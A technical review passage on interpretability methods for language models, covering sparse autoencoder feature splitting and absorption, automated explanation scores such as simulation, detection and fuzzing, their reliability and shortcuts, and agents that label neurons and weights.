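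Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues that counts against taking splitting as evidence that the model itself makes the finer distinctions. The experiment used artificial data consisting of two clusters of points, so there were only two features to find. Yet a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalties. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found that a simple two-way distinction about position was spread across at least ten features, each of which fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. It is hard to see what short label would describe such a feature accurately.

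Small dictionaries have the opposite problem. When an autoencoder has fewer features than there are concepts, it can reduce its error by merging concepts that often occur together. The merged feature isn't a mistake if the model also merges those concepts, which it may.

### Features made of smaller parts

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that many features in a large dictionary are compounds, although splitting suggests that they are simpler than those in a small one. They give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, although they contain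 no new information.

To look for compounds, the team trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features from a dictionary for GPT-2. It learned 2,304 smaller parts and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of a feature for the Android operating system included one for Californian cities.

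Such lists are easy to read meaning into, so the team tested them. They gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features the parts belonged to. It was right 73% of the time on 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts are informative, but they accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. Shi and colleagues add that the second autoencoder used only the directions, so the result does not show that the model treats "Einstein" as a sum of these parts. The parts also come from a sparsity objective and may themselves be compounds.

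"Albert Einstein" is still a good label for when the feature fires, but the result casts doubt on the idea that each feature is one of the model's basic concepts.

Leask and colleagues also moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some duplicated what was already there and made the reconstruction worse. Others improved it, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. For example, a feature for the phrase "make sure" had no counterpart in a dictionary half the size. An investigator who finds no feature for a concept therefore cannot conclude that the model lacks it.

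### Newer training methods

Several newer designs are meant to reduce these faults. A *Matryoshka* autoencoder contains a series of nested dictionaries, and the smaller ones must reconstruct the activations on their own. This makes general concepts more likely to keep their own features. *SAEBench* (2025) compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Shi and colleagues report that going from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction and interpretability scores for every design, but made absorption worse for all except Matryoshka.

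That is an improvement, but Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity still fell in larger Matryoshka dictionaries. Either features fail to activate for reasons other than absorption, or the first-letter test doesn't detect absorption of other kinds of concept. Jin and colleagues also say that the Matryoshka design reconstructs activations less accurately.

Jin and colleagues propose a different remedy, C²R. The ordinary penalty is computed separately for each input, so it doesn't change when a concept is split between one feature in some texts and another feature elsewhere. Suppose a concept appears with strength 1 in 100 texts. The ordinary penalty totals 100 whether one feature covers them all or two features cover 50 each. C²R adds a penalty that squares each feature's activations, sums them over the batch of texts and takes the square root. This added penalty is √100 = 10 for one feature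 and √50 + √50, or about 14.1, for two, so it discourages splitting the concept. To avoid merging unrelated concepts, the penalty compares each feature only with the one whose direction is most similar, and is weighted more heavily the more similar they are.

The C²R paper reports that the method reduces both splitting and absorption without making reconstruction worse. Its proof requires the general concept to be active enough on its own, compared with whatever is specific to the narrower one. This condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs checked. Still, similar directions are only indirect evidence of redundancy, so if the model treats two similar concepts differently, the penalty pushes the autoencoder to blur them.

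Much of the evidence on absorption still comes from spelling. *Tree SAE* (2026), which trains features in a hierarchy, uses the first-letter task to measure both absorption and splitting. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the task to families of concepts, which are closer to what people usually want a feature to detect. Tian and colleagues' test would be a useful complement because it can reveal a gap without anyone naming the concept in advance.

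## What does an automated explanation score measure?

Language models often grade labels as well as write them. Tian and colleagues used these grades to pick well-labelled features for their sensitivity test. An *explanation score* measures how well a reader, usually a language model, can use a label to predict when a component fires. The common ways of computing it are simulation, detection and fuzzing.

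### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the approach in the project that labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, the procedure is:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 writes a label from the neuron's five top-activating examples.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 then receives only the label and some excerpts, without the activations, and guesses the activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
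3. **Compare.** The score is the correlation between the guesses and the true activations.

If a is the true activation on a token, g is the guess, and ā and ḡ are their averages over all tokens, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(g − ḡ) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(g − ḡ)² )

where each sum runs over all the tokens in all the excerpts. A score of 1 means that the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means that they are no help.

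Suppose the label is "days of the week" and the text is "See you on Monday not Friday", with one token per word. The simulator guesses 9 for each day and 0 for the other words. If the neuron's activation is 8 on "Monday", 4 on "Friday" and 0 elsewhere, the score is 72/√(56 × 108), or 0.93. If the neuron fires only on "Monday", the score falls to 0.63. The size of the guesses does not matter, so guessing 5 for each day would give the same scores.

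OpenAI's announcement of the same title reports that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels using the neurons' activations on them. Labels from stronger models also scored higher, though GPT-4's were still worse than those people wrote.

### Detection and fuzzing

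Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a guess for every token, and it works well only with fairly large language models. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposed two tests that use yes-or-no answers and take less compute.

In **detection**, the scorer (the grading language model) receives a label and a set of whole passages, and decides which passages contain something the label describes. The feature fires at least once in some of the passages and never in the others.

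In **fuzzing**, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. One example in the published prompt has a label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The marked tokens fit the label in a sentence about the player Rob Gronkowski, where they are "tight end", but not in a sentence about coaches, where they are "about" and "men". The second sentence is also about football, so a scorer that relied only on topic could get it wrong.

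Both tests can use *balanced accuracy*:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positive examples accepted + share of negative examples rejected)

Suppose a detection test has ten passages on which the feature fires and ten on which it does not. A scorer that accepts nine of the firing passages and rejects eight of the others gets a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. Suppose a fuzzing test has 20 correctly marked passages and five incorrectly marked ones. A scorer that accepts 17 of the 20 and rejects four of the five gets ½ × (0.85 + 0.8) = 0.825. A scorer that always answered "yes" would be right on 80% of these 25 passages, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

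Some studies instead report the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 here too.

### How accurate are the most confident labels?

OpenAI's collection has roughly 1,700 labels with scores of at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues tested 300 of them. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label describes and put each one into a sentence. The team also searched a large body of text for phrases on which the labeled neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered them. They checked the test sentences by hand and removed wrong or ambiguous ones.

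On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that their labels described (sensitivity), and the labels described 50% of the phrases on which the neurons fired (specificity). Huang and colleagues call these precision and recall respectively, the reverse of the usual correspondence, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. One neuron labeled "color-related words" fired in a sentence about shades of violet and pink, but not in one about magenta flowers. It also fired in a sentence about opening a bakery.

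The test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero as firing. Correlation depends mostly on strong activations, so the labels may describe these better than the error rates suggest. But even among these 300 labels, higher simulation scores did not go with greater accuracy, as measured by sensitivity and specificity combined (correlation −0.1). However, the scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and a strong correlation is hard to find in so narrow a range.

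A wrong label can get a high score because of how OpenAI chose the ten excerpts for scoring each neuron, five with top activations and five picked at random. The imagined neuron from earlier has the label "years 2000 and 2001" but fires only on "2000". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random excerpts will include one about 0.5% of the time. In nearly every other case, the wrong label can get a perfect score.

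Huang and colleagues also tested whether labels correctly describe what neurons cause. A model that completes "The year after 2000 is" with "2001" should complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation on the 2023 prompt with its activation on the 2000 prompt should change the answer to "2001". They found no task on which changing a single neuron had this kind of effect, so they also changed groups of neurons.

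The tests covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. For each concept, the researchers ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4 had given them a label about it, then changed the top-ranked ones. On most tasks, though not on numbers, this worked about as well as changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations tracked the concept in the test prompts worked much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the causal effect. GPT-4's labels were therefore mostly no help in finding the neurons that had these effects.

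Many labels are also vague. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's collection contain the phrase "related to". A label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" could refer to all Italian food or just pizza ingredients. A score therefore depends partly on how the scorer interprets the label, and another reader may interpret it differently.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A good measure should give the right label a higher score than one that covers too much or too little. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet".

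| Label | Specificity | Sensitivity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that do at least one. Of the three measures, only overlap ranks "pet" above every other label. Someone who looks only at a neuron's strongest examples is measuring specificity, and will find "animal" as good a label as "pet".

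Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two sanity checks. They started with the right concept for a neuron and a list of the inputs that contain it. In the *missing labels test*, they removed a random half of the inputs from the list. In the *extra labels test*, they doubled the list by adding random inputs that do not contain the concept. Either change makes the list a worse description of the neuron, so the score should fall. The team tried 18 measures on neurons from vision and language models, and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for some of the measures.

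| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, inputs sampled evenly | 99% | 100% |
| Correlation, half top-activating and half random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Overlap | 94% | 100% |

The team required each measure to score at least 90% on both tests and on versions of them with idealised neurons. Only five passed: correlation with evenly sampled inputs, overlap, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and two less common measures. Balanced accuracy, AUC and correlation with top-and-random sampling failed the extra labels test. These are the usual measures for detection, fuzzing and simulation, so all three methods are prone to accepting labels that are too broad.

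The failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the 100 inputs, out of 100,000, that contain its concept. The extra labels test expands the list of inputs labeled as containing the concept to 200, half of them wrong. Overlap falls from 1 to 0.5, but balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, because the list still includes all 100 inputs on which the neuron fires and leaves out 99,800 of the 99,900 on which it does not. Sparse autoencoder features are especially likely to have this problem because they are usually rare.

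Sampling evenly would help, but a language model has to grade every passage, and an even sample must be very large to include many passages on which a rare feature fires. Researchers oversample the strongest examples to avoid grading so many passages. Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how much accuracy this loses, using neurons whose correct labels they knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. They tested how well each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation scored 0.88 on average with even sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling.

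### Good scores for untrained networks

A label can be accurate and still describe something that the model never learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia language models with autoencoders trained on versions of those models with random weights. One version randomised everything, another kept the trained *embeddings* (the numbers that first represent each token), and a third used the models as they were before training. The control was a trained model that received fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had no consistent representation.

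For each autoencoder, a language model labelled 100 features and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained network, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who found that scores separated trained from random one-layer networks.

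Part of the explanation may be that random networks preserve structure that is already in text. Suppose the numbers representing a token are a sum of a few directions,

x = z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + …

with most of the amounts z equal to zero. Multiplying x by any matrix W, including a random one, gives

Wx = z₁·(Wd₁) + z₂·(Wd₂) + …

The directions have changed, but the amounts are the same and most are still zero, so an autoencoder may be able to find the new directions. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplications. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks with such steps may add sparse structure. They leave open which effect matters more.

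The features of the random networks were mostly simple. Many fired on a single token, which makes them easy to label and the labels easy to score. The team measured this simplicity by calculating how widely a feature's activation was spread over different tokens in the examples that activated it most strongly. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but not in later layers of random networks.

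The fuzzing scores were not wrong, because a label that names a word deserves a good score when the feature fires only on that word, whether or not the network has been trained. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score is not evidence that autoencoders find more in trained networks than in random ones. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more. To show that a feature reflects something learned, an investigator needs a comparison with a random network and probably also a measure of how abstract the feature is.

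### Scores that change when the test is repeated

If a score describes a feature, it should stay roughly the same when someone repeats the test with different examples. van der Ben and colleagues checked this for autoencoders on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth measure, purity, which is high when a feature's strongest activations occur only in passages that express the concept in its label. They changed one part of the procedure at a time: the body of text, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels, or the wording of the labels.

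They measured reliability with the *intraclass correlation coefficient*:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance between features measures how much their typical scores differ, and the variance within features measures how much one feature's score changes from test to test. If these are 0.01 and 0.04, the ICC is 0.2, so a fifth of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between features. The paper treats values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. The table gives the results for Pythia first and Apertus second.

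| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model that wrote the labels | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the labels | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection was the most stable measure overall, but it was still unreliable when the examples changed. Simulation had no measurable reliability across random draws. (An estimated share of variance can be negative when the true share is close to zero.) Each draw consisted of ten passages from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly, so the scores changed even between sets of top-activating examples.

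One feature in Pythia got almost the same label in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time. Most of the variation in the simulation score must have come from the passages used for scoring rather than the label, so comparing labels across draws would not have revealed it.

The simulation result warrants caution for two reasons. Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as a guess for each token, but in the prompt they print, they ask for one number per text, so their test may differ from OpenAI's. The average simulation score for Pythia also ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across draws, and a shift shared by all features lowers the ICC they used to measure reliability across draws.

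A shift shared by all features would not change their order, but the order was also unstable. The team measured how much the lists of the ten highest-scoring features overlapped between draws. Two random lists of ten from 250 features share 0.4 features on average. For simulation, detection and purity, the real lists overlapped about as little as random ones, or less. Someone who chose the ten highest-scoring features for closer study would probably have chosen almost entirely different ones with another draw.

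Researchers often use explanation scores to compare autoencoder designs, so van der Ben and colleagues also tested three designs under the same conditions. They report that the design accounted for at most 11% of the variance in scores, for detection on Apertus, though a table in their appendix gives 15% for that case. The text corpus accounted for about half of the variance in that case. A difference between two published scores may therefore reflect the tests more than the autoencoders.

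Differences in score between bodies of text can be real, according to the paper. A feature that fires on encyclopedia articles and not on computer code should score differently on the two, much as the BERT neurons seemed to change meaning between corpora. But this explains the differences between the Pile and C4 less convincingly, because both are general collections. The top-ten lists for simulation on these two overlapped less than random lists would.

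The study used one scoring model and one layer of each language model, so other set-ups may give more reliable scores. It recommends repeating the scoring with several random draws and reporting how much the results change. Averages over many features may be more reliable than scores for single features, as the average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws.

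### A rule that ignores the label

A scorer can show that a label is good only if the test is hard to pass without the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores labels and scores for autoencoder features. The main sample was 1,001 tests of 500 randomly chosen features from GPT-2 small. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash or Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored nearly all of the tests.

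The passages on which a feature fired were 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. That token was therefore almost always marked. In the negative examples, the software almost always put the marks elsewhere. Chen tried the rule "answer yes if the middle token is marked", which uses neither the label nor the text. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

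Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version the website had used. If the marks in the negative examples were instead in random positions, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically significant. Negative examples had 3.6 marks on average and positive ones 1.9, and a rule that only counted the marks, regardless of their positions, scored 0.969.

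These results show that it is possible to pass the test without the label, but not that the language models passed it this way. Chen looked at the examples where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer, 16 for each of three scorers. In 11 of the 16, the marks were correct but the middle token was unmarked, and each scorer still accepted nine or ten of these. In the other five, the middle token was marked but the marks were wrong, and every scorer rejected all five. So the scorers rarely followed the middle-token rule, although 16 examples are too few to be sure. It remains unclear whether the number of marks influenced them.

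Chen also tested whether such cues change which features seem best. In this test, a commercial model called Jev scored 49 features by simulation. Its average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on ordinary text where the strongest activation could be anywhere. The two rankings of the features were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73, so Chen did not find that the cue had reordered them. The two sets of passages also differed in length and in the share of passages on which the feature fired, so the cue may not fully explain the lower average.

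Chen also used the ordinary text to check whether the label mattered. When Jev was given labels from other features, its average score fell from 0.331 to 0.013. An open model with 8 billion weights scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with the wrong ones. The best rule based only on a token's position scored 0.015. Most of Jev's score came from distinguishing tokens within a passage, and only a little from distinguishing passages where the feature fired from random ones. Explanation scores can therefore measure something about the label when the test leaves no easier way to score well.

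OpenAI's original data has a similar weakness. Its files list each neuron's five most activating excerpts before the random ones. Chen found that a rule predicting activity throughout the first five excerpts and none in the rest had an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used this rule. But the comparison shows how high a correlation a simulator can get by recognising the right excerpts, without identifying which tokens in them matter.

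Delphi, a widely used program for detection and fuzzing, no longer puts the strongest activation in the middle by default, but it always marks the same position in its negative examples, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. Chen also found that ten of the 50 test examples for each feature had also been used to write the label. Researchers who rely on such a program to hold out test text need to check that it does.

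### What a score supports

A high score is good evidence that a label helps to predict where a component fires, if the same scorer does much worse with wrong labels and no rule can do as well without the label. This evidence applies only to text like the test passages. OpenAI warned from the start that even high-scoring labels could do very badly on unfamiliar text, because they describe a correlation rather than the mechanism behind it.

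A high score is little evidence of sensitivity, because the usual tests start from passages on which the feature fires. An overseer who wants to use a feature to catch harmful requests therefore has to measure its sensitivity separately. The overseer also has to test the feature on harmless text that resembles harmful requests, because random text will contain few cases that could show the label is too broad.

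A score is even weaker evidence about a neuron's effects. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might help the model count sentences. The explanation "full stops" would get the same high score in either case.

Low scores are also hard to interpret, because a poor label, a weak scorer or an incoherent feature could each be the cause. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) introduces a test that does not use labels. A person or a language model sees five passages, four of which make a feature fire, and has to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose were right 65% of the time on 56 features from a small language model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results for the same features correlated strongly with theirs (0.84).

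A feature that does well on the odd-one-out test but has a low explanation score probably needs a better label. If it does badly on both, rewriting the label is less likely to help. The test also works at different activation strengths, because all four passages come from the same tenth of the feature's range. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower for the weakest activations than for the strongest but still well above guessing, so weak activations often carry information that a label could include.

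## How many labels survive stricter tests, and does more searching find better ones?

A researcher can have a language model write a hundred labels for a component and keep the one with the best score. This raises the share of components that seem to have a good label, while stricter tests lower it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured both effects in their study of single weights.

### Labels for single weights

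The study covers four small language models. Two are *weight-sparse*, which means that training set 98% or 99% of their weights to exactly zero. One of these, made by Gao and colleagues, learned from Python code. The other, made by Drori, learned from simple stories, and it has a dense twin with the same architecture and no restriction on its weights. The fourth model is Pythia-70m, which is also dense. A weight of zero does nothing, so the team sampled only nonzero weights. The procedure for each weight is:

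1. Run the model on a body of text twice, once normally and once with the weight set to zero, and measure how much the prediction changes at each token.
2. Keep the tokens that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side.
3. Show these passages to a language model, normally Gemini 3 Flash, and have it write up to 100 candidate rules. A rule is a short program that answers yes or no for each token, with a one-line description.
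4. Score every candidate and keep the best.

The score uses recovery, the share of the lost performance that comes back when the team restores the weight only where the rule answers yes. It also uses the *inverse*, the same share when they restore the weight only where the rule answers no. If E_no is the model's prediction error with the weight restored only at those "no" tokens, and the other terms are those in the earlier formula for recovery, then

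inverse = (E_ablated − E_no) / (E_ablated − E_intact)

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and answers yes for at least one token and no more than half of them.

The upper limit on coverage excludes the rule "always" and also keeps the expected score of a random rule at or below 0.5. For example, if a rule answers yes at a random 40% of tokens, restoring the weight at those tokens recovers about 40% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovers about 60%, so the score is about 0.4. A random rule within the limit could reach 0.75 only through a coincidence in the text.

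Such accidents are a concern because single weights have tiny effects. One weight in the Python model has the rule "the token is 'import' or 'from'", with a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. Ablating it raises the model's error by 0.00042 from a baseline of about 2.34. Many other weights have effects a hundred times smaller, which is too small to measure reliably.

### Pass rates under stricter tests

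The easiest test scores the winning rule on the text the language model used to write it. A harder test uses fresh text from the same source. The strictest uses ten fresh slices of text, and a weight passes only if its average score is at least 0.75 and reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get. The table gives the share of sampled weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | Fresh text | Ten fresh slices |
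|---|---|---|---|
| Python model (sparse) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Story model (sparse) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Story model (dense) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

It is hard to tell from this table what share of a model's weights is interpretable, because the result depends on the test. For Pythia, the share is either 12% or almost none. For sparse models, the paper's abstract gives 12% to 31%, but only 10% to 15% passed the strictest test.

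The models rank in the same order in every column because stricter tests removed a larger share of passes from the lower-ranked models. Between the first column and the last, the Python model lost 60% of its passes and Pythia lost 97%. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim attribute this difference to the initial scores. More of the dense models' weights scored near 0.5, about the highest score expected from a random rule, and fewer scored near 1. A weight with no real pattern that scores high by luck will probably score closer to chance on new text.

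The team checked this explanation by changing the text and measuring how much of the spread in scores between weights remained, much as van der Ben and colleagues did for explanation scores. About 85% to 90% of the spread remained in the sparse models, but only 47% in Pythia. A weight's score in Pythia therefore depended about as much on the text as on the weight.

The two story models make the fairest comparison, since they share an architecture and a body of text. The sparse model's pass rate was 1.6 times the other's on the easiest test and 6.4 times on the strictest. Comparisons with Pythia are less direct because its sample contained no weights with large effects (those that raise the error by at least 0.0001). In the sparse models, about a quarter of such weights passed the strictest test. Some of the difference between Pythia and the sparse models may therefore come from the difficulty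 of labeling weights that have little effect.

The Python model's fall from 35.3% to 15.0% is also hard to interpret, given how stable its scores were. The published standard errors suggest that the last column uses a larger sample (roughly 440 weights instead of 150), so part of the fall may come from testing different weights.

Labels for single weights can show that a neuron's label is too simple. One neuron in the sparse story model fires on words such as "announced" and "whispered", so "speech verbs" would be a natural label. It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the team examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six of these raise the neuron's activation on speech verbs, three lower it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and seven respond to commas and full stops. The rule for a weight that responds to "would" and "could" failed the test, with a recovery of 0.27 and an inverse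 of 0.73, no better than a random rule could do, but the team still included it in their account of the neuron.

The fresh text always came from the same source as the original, so the study did not test whether the rules work on other kinds of text.

### More candidates, better labellers and richer rules

The pass rate also depends on how many candidate rules the investigator considers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim varied this number from 1 to 150. In the sparse models, the pass rate rose until there were about 100 candidates and then levelled off. It stayed low throughout in the dense models.

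They also tried Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o as the labelling model. For the same weights, the rate differed by up to 30 percentage points, and stronger labelling models found more passing rules. The ranking of the four models under study did not change, presumably because a better labeller helps with all of them.

The verdict also depends on what form the rules can take. One weight in the Python model helps stop the model from closing a quotation too early. When rules could refer only to the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Letting rules refer to tokens up to eight positions back raised the best score to 0.83, which changed the verdict from "not interpretable" to "interpretable" although the model was the same. Even the longer rules rarely use more than two or three neighbouring tokens, and none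 can express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a weight has no simple role.

### How chance produces a winner

Some of the gain from extra candidates is real, since a language model may need several attempts to find the right rule. But extra candidates also give luck more chances. If a worthless rule passes on a given text with probability q, and N such rules succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one passes is

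1 − (1 − q)^N

The table shows what happens when q is 2%.

| Worthless candidates | Chance that at least one passes | Chance that the winner passes on fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 2% |

With 100 candidates each, about 870 of 1,000 weights with no real pattern would seem to have a good label. On fresh text, only about 17 of those 870 labels would pass again. Real candidates are not independent, because one language model writes them all from the same passages, so 100 of them are less likely to include a lucky pass than 100 independent candidates would be. But a q of only 0.13% would be enough to produce Pythia's 12% pass rate on the original text.

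A rule can also fit the original text too closely without lucky sampling. If a few tokens account for most of a weight's effect in that text, a rule that lists them will pass. The labelling model sees exactly those tokens, so it can easily write such a list.

Testing on fresh text deals with both problems, because the rule could not have been written or selected to fit chance patterns in that text. The investigator can then search as widely as the budget allows without inflating the final score. One fresh text may still not be enough when scores are noisy, which is probably why 5% of Pythia's weights passed on one text and only 0.4% on ten. The text also has to stay out of the search, because trying 20 rules on it and reporting the best makes it part of the selection.

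Testing labels on fresh text can't correct a flaw in the measure itself, such as a grader that gives higher scores to labels written in its own style. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate articles for writing and testing labels, and also guards against this bias by having each of two language models test the labels that the other wrote. The tests include passages where the feature does not fire but a similar one does, so a label that is slightly too broad is more likely to fail.

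### Agents that test their own labels

A language model can also test a label with experiments and revise it. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an early system that did this for vision models. MAIA used GPT-4V to write small programs that retrieved the 15 images that most activated a neuron, generated new images, or edited existing ones. For example, it could check whether a neuron that fired on a dog in a bow tie also fired on a child in a bow tie.

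The team tested MAIA's labels separately from its search. For each label, a new copy of GPT-4 described seven images that should activate the neuron and seven unrelated ones. The team pooled the descriptions based on labels from MAIA, human experts and MILAN, an earlier system that labels top-activating images in one step. Another copy of GPT-4 then chose the descriptions that fit each label best and those that fit it least, and an image generator drew them. Pooling makes incomplete labels easier to detect. If a neuron fires on trains and dogs but its label mentions only trains, the images that should not activate it may include a dog, and the neuron would fire on that image.

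MAIA's labels predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three vision models, and often about as well as the experts' labels. Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial neurons with known correct labels. Human judges rated MAIA's label closer to the correct one than MILAN's 73% of the time, and closer than the experts' 53% of the time. The researchers still advise human supervision, because MAIA sometimes looked for evidence that confirmed its first idea or drew conclusions from very few images.

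*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a later study by other researchers, was less favourable to MAIA. It tested labels for 100 neurons in each of two vision models. Paid raters judged whether images fitted a label, and the researchers estimated the correlation between these judgements and the neuron's activation over a whole collection of images. MAIA's labels had an average correlation of 0.125, compared with 0.160 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.195 for one-concept labels from Oikarinen and Weng's linear method. Neither of the other two methods runs experiments.

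Two of the study's four authors had created both of the better-scoring methods. The same image-text model helped write the winning labels, choose the test images and combine the ratings. But the linear method still beat MAIA in both vision models when the team combined the ratings without that model. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that MAIA's labels are too specific because it concentrates too much on strong activations, and that its quality varies from neuron to neuron. MAIA cost them $0.65 to $1.16 per neuron, including reruns for neurons that had no label after the first attempt.

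#### InterpAgent

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a much cheaper agent for language models. It starts with a one-shot label for a sparse autoencoder feature and revises it over four rounds. In each round, it writes texts that should activate the feature and matched texts that should not, and runs both through the model. It then scores the label on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and revises it to address the weakest scores.

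In a trial with GPT-4o mini on 26 features, this took 13 model calls, about 17,000 tokens and three minutes per feature. It cost $0.006 per feature, 34 times as much as a one-shot label. The paper estimates that stronger models would cost up to $0.13 per feature, but its estimate for GPT-4o mini is only a third of the measured cost, so the other estimates may also be too low.

The team ranked the original label and the four revised ones on the seven measures. A revised label came first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The team presents these figures as a consistent gain over one-shot labelling.

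But four revised labels were competing with one original. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revised label would come first 80% of the time. If the four revised labels were so alike that they always got the same score, they would come first 50% of the time. The published results fall within or just above this range, so they don't show that a typical revision is better than the original. With GPT-4o mini, the original label came first for more than a third of features, and the first revision for fewer than one in ten.

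The agent revised its labels to improve the same seven scores, so the measure was not independent of the search either. An optional test of the feature's effects did not count towards the ranking.

One of the paper's examples shows both a real improvement and a noisy test. The original label for a feature was about "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions added that the text is informal French, which matches the feature's top-activating examples. But two revisions with almost the same wording got opposite results. The texts that should activate the feature did so 2.5 standard deviations more strongly than the matched texts for one revision, but 0.7 standard deviations less strongly for the other. The wording can hardly explain this gap, so it probably comes from the small sets of test texts.

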